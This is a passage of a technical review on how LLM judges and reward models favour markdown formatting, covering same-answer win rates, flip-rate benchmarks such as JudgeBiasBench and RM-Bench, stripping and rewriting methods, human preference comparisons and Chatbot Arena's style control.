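A judge could learn good and bad habits from the same data, so knowing where a preference came from does not show whether it is justified. Experiments that change the labels and then measure accuracy are more useful.

#### Do corrected scores track quality better?

If formatting is mostly a bias, correcting for it should bring rankings closer to those from benchmarks with known correct answers. If formatting is part of quality, the correction should leave that agreement unchanged or reduce it. If the overlap view is right, the correction removes some bias and some quality, so agreement might rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

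The choice of benchmark affects this comparison. A mathematics benchmark does not measure how clearly an answer is explained, so a correction that penalised well-organised answers could still improve agreement with it.

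## How strongly judges favour markdown

In published tests that compare the same answer with and without formatting, most LLM judges choose the formatted version well over half the time. The size of the preference varies with the judge, the kind of formatting and the subject of the question. The preference matters less when one answer is clearly better than the other.

### Bold text, lists and emoji

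Zhang and colleagues, whose same-answer test gave bold text a win rate of 89.5% with GPT-4 Turbo, also tested lists, emoji, links, exclamation marks and affirmative phrases. They repeated the test on six other models that score or compare answers. The table gives the win rate of the version that kept the element:

| Judge | Kind of model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
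| Skywork-Critic | LLM trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model trained to compare pairs | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr-Beta | Chatbot used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

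Six of the seven judges favour bold text, but their preferences differ on almost everything else. GPT-4 Turbo favours emoji, while FsfairX strongly marks them down. A developer who trained a chatbot with FsfairX and evaluated it with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore discourage emoji in training and reward them in evaluation.

ArmoRM's preference varied widely with the type of formatting. It chose the bold version almost every time but showed no preference on lists. Its 55% win rate for emoji could also be chance, since with 200 pairs a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to 7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute ArmoRM's relatively weak bias to its design, which scores several specific qualities of an answer instead of giving one general impression, though this evidently did not help with bold text.

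The paper describes Zephyr-Beta as biased only towards exclamation marks and links, but it is also biased against bold and emoji. Its results of 37.5% for bold and 26.5% for emoji are too far below 50% to be chance. Unlike the other judges' scores, Zephyr-Beta's score measures how much more likely it is than its base model to write the answer.

Correcting a judge's other biases does not necessarily remove its format bias. Other researchers made OffsetBias-RM by retraining FsfairX on data meant to correct several known biases, but not format bias. The win rate for bold fell from 95.5% with FsfairX to 77.5% with OffsetBias-RM, but the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

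The figures for links are the hardest to interpret because deleting a link removes information as well as formatting. A judge could also have a good reason to prefer the version without the link, since small models sometimes invent web addresses. Bold text raises fewer of these problems, so the bold column is probably the best evidence of a preference for formatting itself.

### Markdown against plain prose

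Chatbots rarely use bold text without other formatting. Soumik paired a markdown answer with a prose answer for each of 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, following instructions and creative writing. Five judges each compared every pair in both orders.

Their scores (the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose), with the equivalent win rates for markdown:

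- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76 (88%)
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.72 (86%)
- Claude Sonnet 4: 0.68 (84%)
- Llama 3.3 70B: 0.40 (70%)
- GPT-4o: 0.10 (55%)

With 100 verdicts, a score near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2, probably more because the two orders of each pair are not independent. So GPT-4o may have no overall preference. The order of the top three could also be chance, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is much too large to be due to chance.

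A preference for long answers doesn't explain these scores. Soumik also paired short answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but slightly favoured the short answers, scoring −0.12 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the longer one. GPT-4o was close to neutral on both. Soumik concludes that the markdown preference is much larger than the length preference for every judge, but Llama scored higher for length (0.44) than for markdown (0.40).

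#### The pattern by topic

The averages conceal large differences between topics:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
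| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of its verdicts on mathematics and all 20 on factual questions, but had no preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's near-neutral overall score of 0.10 combines a moderate preference for markdown on factual questions with a preference for prose in creative writing.

Each of these scores rests on only 20 verdicts, from ten questions judged in both orders. A score near zero could be off by 0.4 or more, so GPT-4o's −0.15 for coding is weak evidence that it prefers prose there. Even its −0.45 for creative writing could reflect the particular ten questions used. There is stronger evidence that judges favour markdown least in creative writing, since all five had their lowest score there.

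The topic scores roughly match the presentation view's prediction of a strong preference for markdown on technical questions and a weak one on fiction. If judges simply gave extra credit for every markdown symbol, stories in markdown should have done well too. But the scores also fit the explanation that judges have learned what a good technical answer usually looks like, regardless of whether the layout helps the reader. They could have learned this because technical answers on the web and in chatbot training data often have headings and lists, while stories rarely do.

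Averaged over the five judges, the score is 0.57 for coding questions and 0.76 for factual ones. Usefulness also doesn't explain this difference, since we might expect markdown to help most with code. But with so few questions per topic, the difference may not mean much.

#### What limits the result

Since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions of every answer, no judge could favour one because of who wrote it. But if it writes good markdown and slightly stilted prose, judges might choose the markdown versions because they are better written. Using fixed rules to strip the formatting from the markdown answers would have avoided this.

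Soumik also tested only full markdown against plain prose. Two models compared on a leaderboard usually both use markdown, one more heavily than the other, and a judge that penalises unbroken prose may score an answer the same whether it has four headings or eight.

Soumik ran the judge models between April and June 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Soumik considers the preference a bias partly because two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown less often than four of the five judges did.

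### When the worse answer has the better formatting

A same-answer test shows how consistently a judge favours markdown, but not how strongly. Suppose two judges mark answers out of ten, and one adds 0.1 for markdown while the other adds 3. When the content is the same, both choose the markdown answer every time. But if the plain answer deserves two marks more than the markdown one, the first judge picks it and the second still picks the markdown answer.

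A win rate of 98% could come from a very slight preference, especially with reward models, which pick the higher-scoring version even if the scores differ only in the third decimal place. To find out how much formatting counts, researchers give the better formatting to the worse answer and measure how often the judge picks that answer.

#### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, whose three answer styles were described above, was an early large test of this kind. It has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling. Liu and colleagues used it to test nearly 40 reward models in 2024. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even the best models struggled to do better than chance.

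This failure is striking because developers use these models to guide training. But length also changes in most of these comparisons, so markdown may account for only part of it.

Liu and colleagues also found that chatbots trained directly on preference data did better at scoring answers than ordinary reward models. Zephyr-Beta, one such chatbot, was the only model in the table above that did not favour bold text, but one model is too few to show that the two findings are connected.

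#### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating formatting. It tests judges for twelve biases, including "beauty bias", a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong.

The researchers began with pairs of answers that people had already compared, leaving out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, removing attractive formatting from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 304 for which its verdict still matched the human one. Each of the 18 judges evaluated both the original and the rewritten pairs.

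The main result is the flip rate, which is the share of correct verdicts on the original pairs that became wrong on the rewritten ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 267 of the 304 original pairs correctly and switched to the wrong answer on about 59 of those, a flip rate of 22.1%. This was its highest rate among the twelve biases and about twice its rate for length.

Other general-purpose models ranged from 12.2% for Kimi-K2-Instruct to about 42% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with o4-mini at 13.7%. Models trained specifically to judge did worse, at 36% to 62%. Reward models ranged from 20% to 50%. Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.8% to 20.4% between versions, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger and cleaner preference data.

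They also conclude that reasoning makes judges less prone to bias in general. The evidence is mixed for formatting bias, because Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not describe as having advanced reasoning, has the lowest flip rate.

The benchmark does not isolate formatting perfectly. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the wrong answer gains bold text and a heading, but also the phrase "After careful calculation", which might sway a judge by itself. The rewriting model had instructions to leave everything else alone as far as possible, but this controls the wording less strictly than stripping the markdown by rule.

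Flip rates also include changes due to chance. A judge that picked answers at random would lose about half of its correct verdicts on the second round, even without bias. JudgeLM-7B was right on only 55% of the original pairs, so its flip rate of 35.9% is weak evidence of formatting bias. Better judges are less random, but their verdicts also change in both directions. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points despite an overall flip rate of 10.2%. Zhou and colleagues report the reverse flips only for the twelve biases combined, so the net effect of formatting alone on accuracy is unknown.

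The filter probably has the opposite effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest markdown score of Soumik's five judges. If the added formatting led it to choose the worse answer, the pair dropped out of the benchmark. The pairs on which formatting was most misleading may therefore be missing, which would make every judge look more robust than it is.

The benchmark also puts the attractive formatting only on the worse answer, so a judge biased against markdown would look robust, or even unusually accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* makes this criticism of earlier bias tests and recommends putting each cue on both answers. In creative writing, where GPT-4o seemed to favour prose, a test with markdown only on the worse answer could miss that bias entirely.

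Despite these problems, the flip rates suggest that formatting affects verdicts much less than the same-answer results might imply. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown over equivalent prose about 84% of the time, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept more than three quarters of its correct verdicts when the formatting favoured the wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the judges and the questions differ, but it is consistent with a preference that often decides close contests and less often overrides a clear difference in quality. This is still a serious problem for leaderboards, where many contests are close.

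#### SciStyleBench

Writing style, like formatting, can make a weak answer look better. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can recognise weak content despite impressive writing. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 scientific ideas from machine-learning conference papers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in several styles, such as verbose, grandiose and overconfident. It also wrote versions with weaker content by removing supporting substance or adding logical flaws. None of the styles is defined by markdown, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure the effect of headings or bold text.

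The closest thing to a test of style against quality pairs a strong idea in plain language with a weak idea in persuasive language. Four general-purpose models gave the strong idea a higher score in 55.4% of cases on average. This figure is not comparable with an ordinary win rate, where chance is 50%, because the judges scored each idea separately and Ji and colleagues counted equal scores as failures. A judge that gave every idea seven out of ten would get 0%, even though it showed no preference for persuasive writing.

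Results also varied greatly between judges. When the judges had no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B gave the strong idea the higher score in 94% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%, so an average across judges does not describe any of them well.

It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to style. The same four models scored the stronger idea higher only 50.4% of the time on other pairs that differed in substance, most of which had no persuasive styling. They seem to have had trouble recognising a stronger idea however it was written.

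The judges scored five qualities, including novelty, rigour and clarity, and a change of style affected the clarity score most. A judge should arguably give a clearer text a higher score for clarity, but it is harder to decide how much that score should count towards the overall verdict.

### Judges released in 2026

No published test seems to have isolated the effect of markdown on a judge released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, but it combines the effects of markdown and length.

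Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several recent judges on a sample of 1,350 RM-Bench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was right on 88.4% of the pairs overall, but lost 11.3 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The study also covers 14 decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe's Jev lost 12.9 points, and the other decision models lost between 15.0 and 33.1.

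Recent judges can therefore still be misled by style, though GPT-5.6 did far better than the near-random results of 2024. Subramanian calls the loss a length bias, but the more elaborate answers may have more markdown, more detail or both. The study also includes GPT-5.6 with reasoning and Claude Opus 5.5, the judges of most interest here, but gives no RM-Bench results for either.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 500 RM-Bench prompts. On pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, Jev was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. This is a difference between two judges, so it does not show how much accuracy GPT-6 Astra lost to style. Jev also trailed by 7 to 28 points on other benchmarks covering expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, so it may sometimes have chosen the wrong answer because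 it could not find the mistake, rather than because of the answer's style.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that, in the same experiments, elaborate writing in the wrong answer lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.8 points, although Jev did not generally prefer the longer of two answers. Something other than length may therefore have caused the drop. Markdown is an obvious candidate, but so is the added detail.

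A low-confidence verdict is normally a useful warning of such mistakes, because an evaluator can send it to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues found that this works less well when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They measured how well Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.84 when the styles matched and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and Jev was sometimes confident in verdicts that were wrong.

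Other biases have changed too unevenly to show how markdown bias has changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested nine biases, not including formatting, on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and on two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. After allowing for chance, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. The newer judges also marked down padded answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. But they reacted to an emotional tone or an added citation as strongly as the older judges did.

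Developers may have trained the markdown preference out of their newest models, as they seem to have done with position bias, or it may have survived, as the reaction to tone has. Researchers could check with the 50 pairs and scoring script that Soumik has published. Running the pairs in both orders takes only 100 judgements per judge. Anyone who has run a new judge on all of RM-Bench could also report separately the comparisons between the benchmark's two detailed styles.

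## Whether stripping removes content as well as formatting

Comparing an answer with its stripped version is a fair test of formatting bias only if stripping preserves all the content. Removing bold from a few words nearly always does, but stripping a table often loses which row and column each entry belonged to, and preferring the intact table is then reasonable.

### What markdown can carry

A chatbot might answer a question about recycling collections with this table:

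```
| Street    | Paper   | Glass   |
|-----------|---------|---------|
| Elm Road  | Monday  | Friday  |
| Oak Road  | Tuesday |         |
| Mill Lane |         | Tuesday |
```

A script that deletes the bars, the dashes and the spare spaces leaves this:

```
Street Paper Glass
Elm Road Monday Friday
Oak Road Tuesday
Mill Lane Tuesday
```

Tuesday is paper day on Oak Road and glass day on Mill Lane, but after stripping, the last two rows look alike. The word check in step 4 of the procedure would not catch this. The empty cells cause the ambiguity; if every cell were filled, a patient reader could still match each day to its column. If the script also joined the lines, the rows would start to merge.

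In code, the spaces at the start of a line can carry meaning:

```
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
    print(total)
```

Suppose a Python program adds up prices in a loop and its last line prints the total. If that line is indented inside the loop, the program prints a running total after every price. If it starts at the left margin, the program prints only the final total. A script that removes the indentation from every line makes it impossible to tell which one the author meant, and Python will refuse to run the result.

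Nested lists depend on indentation, so stripping it can change their meaning. In a set of instructions, a sub-step meant for one case can then seem to apply to every case.

Stripping bold type usually removes little content. A warning not to mix two cleaning products means the same without bold, though a hurried reader is more likely to miss it. The exception is text that refers to its own formatting, such as "an adult should do the steps in bold". Stripping strikethrough is worse, because deleting the tildes from "The meeting is on ~~Monday~~ Tuesday" leaves both days in the sentence with no sign that Monday was crossed out.

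### Deleting the symbols

Each of the three common ways to get a plain version of an answer changes something besides the formatting. Deleting the symbols by rule changes the wording least, but it can still remove too much or too little.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives stripping rules meant to keep every character that carries information. They replace an image with its description, a link with its visible words and a code block with the code inside it. They delete asterisks as italics markers only if the neighbouring characters fit that use, which protects the multiplication signs in `3*4*5`. The link rule discards the web address. This did no harm in the study, where the researchers only wanted to compare the lengths of answers, but it would matter when judging an answer to a user who had asked where to download a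 form.

Deletion also leaves a lot of structure in place. In the same study, two newer Qwen models often wrote documents with bullets, bold section labels and a closing "Summary", so the researchers added a second pass to remove these. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tries to detect whether one model learned from another's answers. After the researchers removed markdown and mathematical markup, some answers still had headings such as "Step 1: Define", and nine of Qwen3-8B's ten most characteristic writing patterns were unchanged.

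These leftovers could bias a stripping test in either direction. If the structure that remains still raises a judge's scores, the test understates the overall effect of structure. If the stripped answer reads like a page of notes, with labels alone on their lines, the judge may score it lower for clumsy writing, and the test overstates the effect of the markdown.

### Rewriting the answer as prose

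A model that rewrites the recycling table can keep the connections that deletion destroys, as in "Mill Lane has its glass collected on Tuesday." But it also has to interpret the empty cells. "Oak Road has no glass collection" is a reasonable guess, but perhaps whoever made the table didn't know the day.

Rewriting models also tidy up grammar and shorten answers, as with the safety answers in RM-Bench that lost more than half their length. Silent corrections are the most awkward change for a stripping test. If the rewrite fixes a wrong sum, a judge should prefer it, and that preference will partly hide any bias toward markdown. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) guards against this in the opposite task, where a model turns mathematical solutions into polished textbook format. The prompt tells the model to keep the same steps and final answer, and not to fix errors. An evaluator could borrow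 that instruction, but would still have to check that the model followed it.

### Asking for an answer without markdown

The evaluator can also ask the original model for a new answer in plain text. This answer is usually fluent, and it shows how the model would perform in a text message or anywhere else that doesn't display markdown. However, its facts and mistakes may differ from those in the first answer.

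In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. With the instruction, eleven of the models used no headings, bullets, bold text or numbered lists, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used only a few.

The instruction to avoid markdown also changed the punctuation, which it didn't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.53 to none. GPT-4.1 barely changed, from 10.62 to 9.10. Freeburg is mostly interested in the dashes that remain, as a possible trace of markdown in the training data, but the ones that disappear are a bigger problem for a stripping test. Sentences without dashes have to be built differently, so Claude's plain essays probably differ from its ordinary ones in style as well as layout, and GPT-4.1's probably differ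 less. A comparison between the two models would also reflect that difference. Freeburg did not measure whether the essays lost any content, and essays on everyday topics rarely need tables.

Instructions about style can have larger side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to adopt one trait at a time, such as being concise, friendly or polite. An LLM judge then compared each answer with one written without the instruction. Answers from models told to be concise won 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Telling Llama 3 to be expert as well as concise raised its win rate for expertise from 28.1% to 70.9%, but lowered its win rate for concision from 81.2% to 48.2%.

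None of these instructions mentioned markdown, and the judge, Qwen3-8B, may associate long, formatted answers with expertise. Still, a model told to avoid lists may well write less, since lists make it easy to add items.

Asking for a particular format can even change whether the answer is right. Lee and colleagues gave models science questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Asking Qwen3-32B for a fixed markdown layout lowered its accuracy by 3.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the subject. But Nemotron 3 Nano did better when asked for JSON. By default, it tended to start logic puzzles with a markdown table, which it filled in before working through the clues. With JSON, it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, so the problem may be smaller for recent models. The researchers did not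 test asking models to avoid markdown.

Stripping the formatting from a finished answer seems a better way to measure format bias than asking the model for a new, unformatted one. An evaluator who asks for a new one should also collect a second ordinary answer to each prompt, to see how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

### RATE: rewriting twice

Rewriting a finished answer still leaves the problem of unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with it by rewriting each answer twice. They designed the method to find out what reward models respond to, and tested it on qualities such as sentiment and length. Applied to markdown, it would work like this:

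1. Take a formatted answer y to a prompt x.
2. Have a model remove the markdown and change nothing else. Call the result y₀.
3. Have the same model put markdown back into y₀ and change nothing else. Call the result y₁.
4. Score y₁ and y₀ with the reward model and subtract.

With R for the reward model's score, the estimated effect of markdown is the average over all the formatted answers:

effect = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

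The formula compares two rewrites, y₁ and y₀, and leaves out the original answer. If the rewriting model always fixes spelling and smooths the prose, it does so in both rewrites, and the effect of those changes cancels out. For answers that were originally plain, the model adds markdown and then removes it, and the evaluator again subtracts the plain rewrite's score from the formatted rewrite's. Averaging the two effects, weighted by the number of answers of each kind, gives an overall estimate.

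Reber and colleagues checked the method on a quality that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the openings. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, without being asked. One review scored −7.6 with its errors. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the same after a second rewrite restored the vowel.

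Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0, which is presumably correct. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

With a judge that compares pairs, the evaluator can use y₁ and y₀ as the two versions in a same-answer test.

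The proof behind RATE needs two assumptions, and markdown puts some strain on both:

- The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model that adds headings has to write some words to put in them, and a model that removes headings may delete those words.
- The unintended changes must not alter how much the reward model values the markdown. But if the first rewrite cuts a long answer to one paragraph, headings may add less than they would have in the original.

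RATE doesn't measure how much content the rewriting removes, either. If the first rewrite leaves out Mill Lane's glass collection, the second can't restore it, so both versions lack it. The comparison is fair, but both answers being compared are damaged. An evaluator who wants to know whether stripping damages answers has to measure that separately.

### A stripping test that cleared the judge

The LaTeX experiment in *The Format Tax*, described earlier, indicated that bias against the markup in its judge, GPT-5.2, explained little of the drop in scores. GPT-5 nano, without extended reasoning, scored 61.7% when it wrote freely. It scored 4.8 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX, and still 4.0 points lower after the LaTeX was stripped. Stripping reduced the average loss across the experiment's five models from 9.6 points to 8.7.

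Stripping might have damaged the text, and the damage could have offset any gain from removing markup that the judge penalized. The scores would then hardly change even if the judge were biased.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that stripping seriously damages GPT-5 nano's text. The model first wrote its answer freely and then converted it to LaTeX in a separate step. It scored 1.5 points below free writing with the LaTeX in place, and only 0.5 points below after stripping. Serious damage would probably have lowered the stripped score further.

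Judge bias seems more likely with Qwen3-8B, which regained 3.6 points after stripping. It regained the same amount after stripping when it had first written an answer and then converted it to LaTeX. The judge may have penalized something about this model's LaTeX, such as badly formed commands, though the gain was smaller when the model used extended reasoning.

None of this rules out a bias towards markdown in judges. A LaTeX document opens with several lines of setup that readers don't want, while markdown is the usual style of the chatbots that judges are built from. The experiment also had judges score each answer separately, and a judge can give two versions the same score but still choose one of them every time it compares them side by side.

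### Controls for lost content

#### Questions about the answer

To test whether stripping removed content, the evaluator can write questions about each original answer and have people or a model answer them from either the original or the stripped version. A good question can't be answered by guessing or from prior knowledge, such as "On which day is glass collected on Mill Lane?" The choices should include "Can't tell."

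If readers do about equally well with both versions, the evaluator still needs to show that the test was large enough to detect a loss. An equivalence test does this. The evaluator chooses in advance the largest loss that wouldn't matter, say 3 points, then checks that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Suppose readers get 380 of 400 questions right from the originals and 376 right from the stripped versions, including 8 they get right only from the original and 4 only from the stripped version. The difference is 1 point, and the formula for paired results given earlier puts the 90% interval at about −0.4 to 2.4 points. That is inside the margin, so the evaluator can say that stripping removed very little of what the questions covered. With only 100 questions and the same percentages, the interval would be about −1.8 to 3.8 points, and the result would be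 inconclusive.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used an equivalence test on a related problem. The researchers added short markers to answers, such as a mention of popular opinion, and left the main text unchanged. The judge's scores fell by between 0.57 and 1.56 points, depending on the marker. Human ratings of quality stayed within a margin of 0.30 points, so a real fall in quality couldn't explain the drop in the judge's scores.

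#### A harmless edit

A judge might also react to any change in the text. A placebo edit tests for this by changing characters without changing the content or formatting. In markdown, for example, an asterisk can replace a hyphen as a bullet, and double underscores can replace double asterisks for bold type. In a same-answer test, the edited version should win half the time. For a plain version made by rewriting, the matching placebo is a rewrite that keeps the markdown. If the judge prefers that rewrite to the original 60% of the time, it favors the rewriting model's prose, and the evaluator should not attribute that preference to formatting.

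The opposite check is to remove content on purpose and test whether the judge detects the loss. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so they can clearly detect a large loss. A flattened table loses much less content, so a better check for a stripping test would remove a single row or one step of a procedure.

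#### Separate results for tables and code

Soumik did not measure tables or code blocks separately, and an overall win rate can hide the effect of stripping them. In the worked example with 400 prompts, model A's win rate fell by ten points. Suppose 80 of those prompts had a table or code in at least one answer, and A's win rate fell by 30 points on them and by 5 points on the other 320. A would then win 24 fewer prompts in the first group and 16 fewer in the second, so a fifth of the prompts would account for 60% of the drop.

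That could mean that stripping destroyed the tables, or that the judge's format bias is strongest where there is the most formatting. If readers of the stripped versions do much worse on the content questions for those 80 prompts, at least part of the 30-point drop probably reflects lost content. In that case, the 5-point drop on the other prompts is the better estimate of format bias, though only for answers without tables or code.

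## Whether human readers share the preference

People also seem to prefer formatted answers. The only direct comparison in this section suggests that their preference is weaker than that of most LLM judges, but it involved just two people. In far larger studies of public votes, the more heavily formatted answer tends to win. However, the answers also differ in content, so formatting may not be the reason.

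### Two people and five judges

Soumik took 30 of the 50 pairs described earlier and asked people which version, markdown or prose, they would prefer to read and use. Two people completed the task properly: Soumik and a volunteer. The table compares them with the five judges on the same pairs:

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 63% | 37% |
| Second person | 50% | 50% |
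| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

The two people together chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that those four judges are biased because people do not share their preference. He adds that GPT-4o's milder preference may reflect a real advantage in readability. The table understates Llama's preference, since Llama almost never chose prose and presumably called the remaining pairs ties. If each tie counts as half a win, Llama's rate is 85% and GPT-4o's is 57%, which matches the rate for the two people.

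The gap is large, but the human side of the comparison is weak. One of the two people was the author, who knew what the study was testing. Soumik shuffled the order of the answers, but that cannot hide which answer has the headings. The two people also agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. Soumik takes this as a sign that the choice is ambiguous for readers. But the two may have had firm, different tastes, and one verdict per person on each pair is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

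Soumik gives the 57% a margin of error of 13 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far outside the range. But that margin accounts only for chance in 60 verdicts, not for the possibility that two other readers would have liked markdown much more. Even with many different readers, a study would need about 400 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 57% from no preference.

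Soumik excluded the verdicts of a third volunteer, who picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The exclusion seems fair, and it did not create the gap, because including those verdicts would have lowered the human figure to 53%.

Soumik showed people rendered markdown and states that this matched what the judges saw, but text judges receive the raw symbols. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the gap, since people reading raw symbols would presumably have liked the markdown less. And if a judge is meant to stand in for someone using a chat window, the rendered version is the right one to show people.

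Soumik reports only overall figures for the two people. A breakdown by topic would have been more useful, because the judges favoured markdown most on mathematics and factual questions. If the two people did too, part of the judges' preference would look justified.

### Style control

Public leaderboards collect far more human verdicts than this. In August 2024, LMSYS, as the research group that ran Chatbot Arena was then called, used them to estimate how much style affects votes. *Does style matter?*, the article by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang quoted earlier, introduced the method now known as style control. It cited *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 paper by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, among earlier studies suggesting that people may favour "pretty" and more detailed answers.

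Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry regression for each way in which the two answers look different:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = r_A − r_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + g₄d₄

As before, r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings. The four values of d measure how the answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. The four coefficients, g, are estimated from the votes along with the ratings. If answers with more bold text win more often than their models' ratings predict, the coefficient for bold is positive. The bold term then accounts for some of the wins of models that use a lot of bold text, and those models' ratings fall.

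Each difference is relative to the total for the pair:

d = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, d is only about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, the gap is also 20 tokens, but d is about −0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that the coefficients could be compared.

#### Length against markdown

LMSYS ran the regression with length and markdown together, and then with each alone:

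| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown ranked second, with a much smaller effect. If two models have equal ratings and one gives an answer that is one unit longer on the rescaled measure, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. If its answer is instead one unit higher on all three of lists, headings and bold, its chance rises to about 52%.

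If the regression leaves out length, the same difference in markdown raises A's chance to about 55%. Including length removes roughly two thirds of markdown's apparent effect, because long answers usually contain more markdown.

The effect on rankings was less one-sided. These are some models' places in the overall ranking, before and after each kind of control:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
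|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the ranking controlled only for length and eight when it controlled only for markdown, even though length had the larger coefficient. This can happen because a model's rating changes by the coefficient multiplied by how far the model's style differs from its rivals'. A model that writes plain answers of ordinary length gains little from a length control and a lot from a markdown control. However, some of the shift under the markdown-only control is due to length.

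According to the article's summary, Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. But with both controls, it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

LMSYS warned that the analysis could miss factors that affect both style and quality. For example, a model that reasons step by step will write a longer answer and may also get more questions right. Controlling for length would then remove some of the credit for reasoning well.

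### What Arena does now

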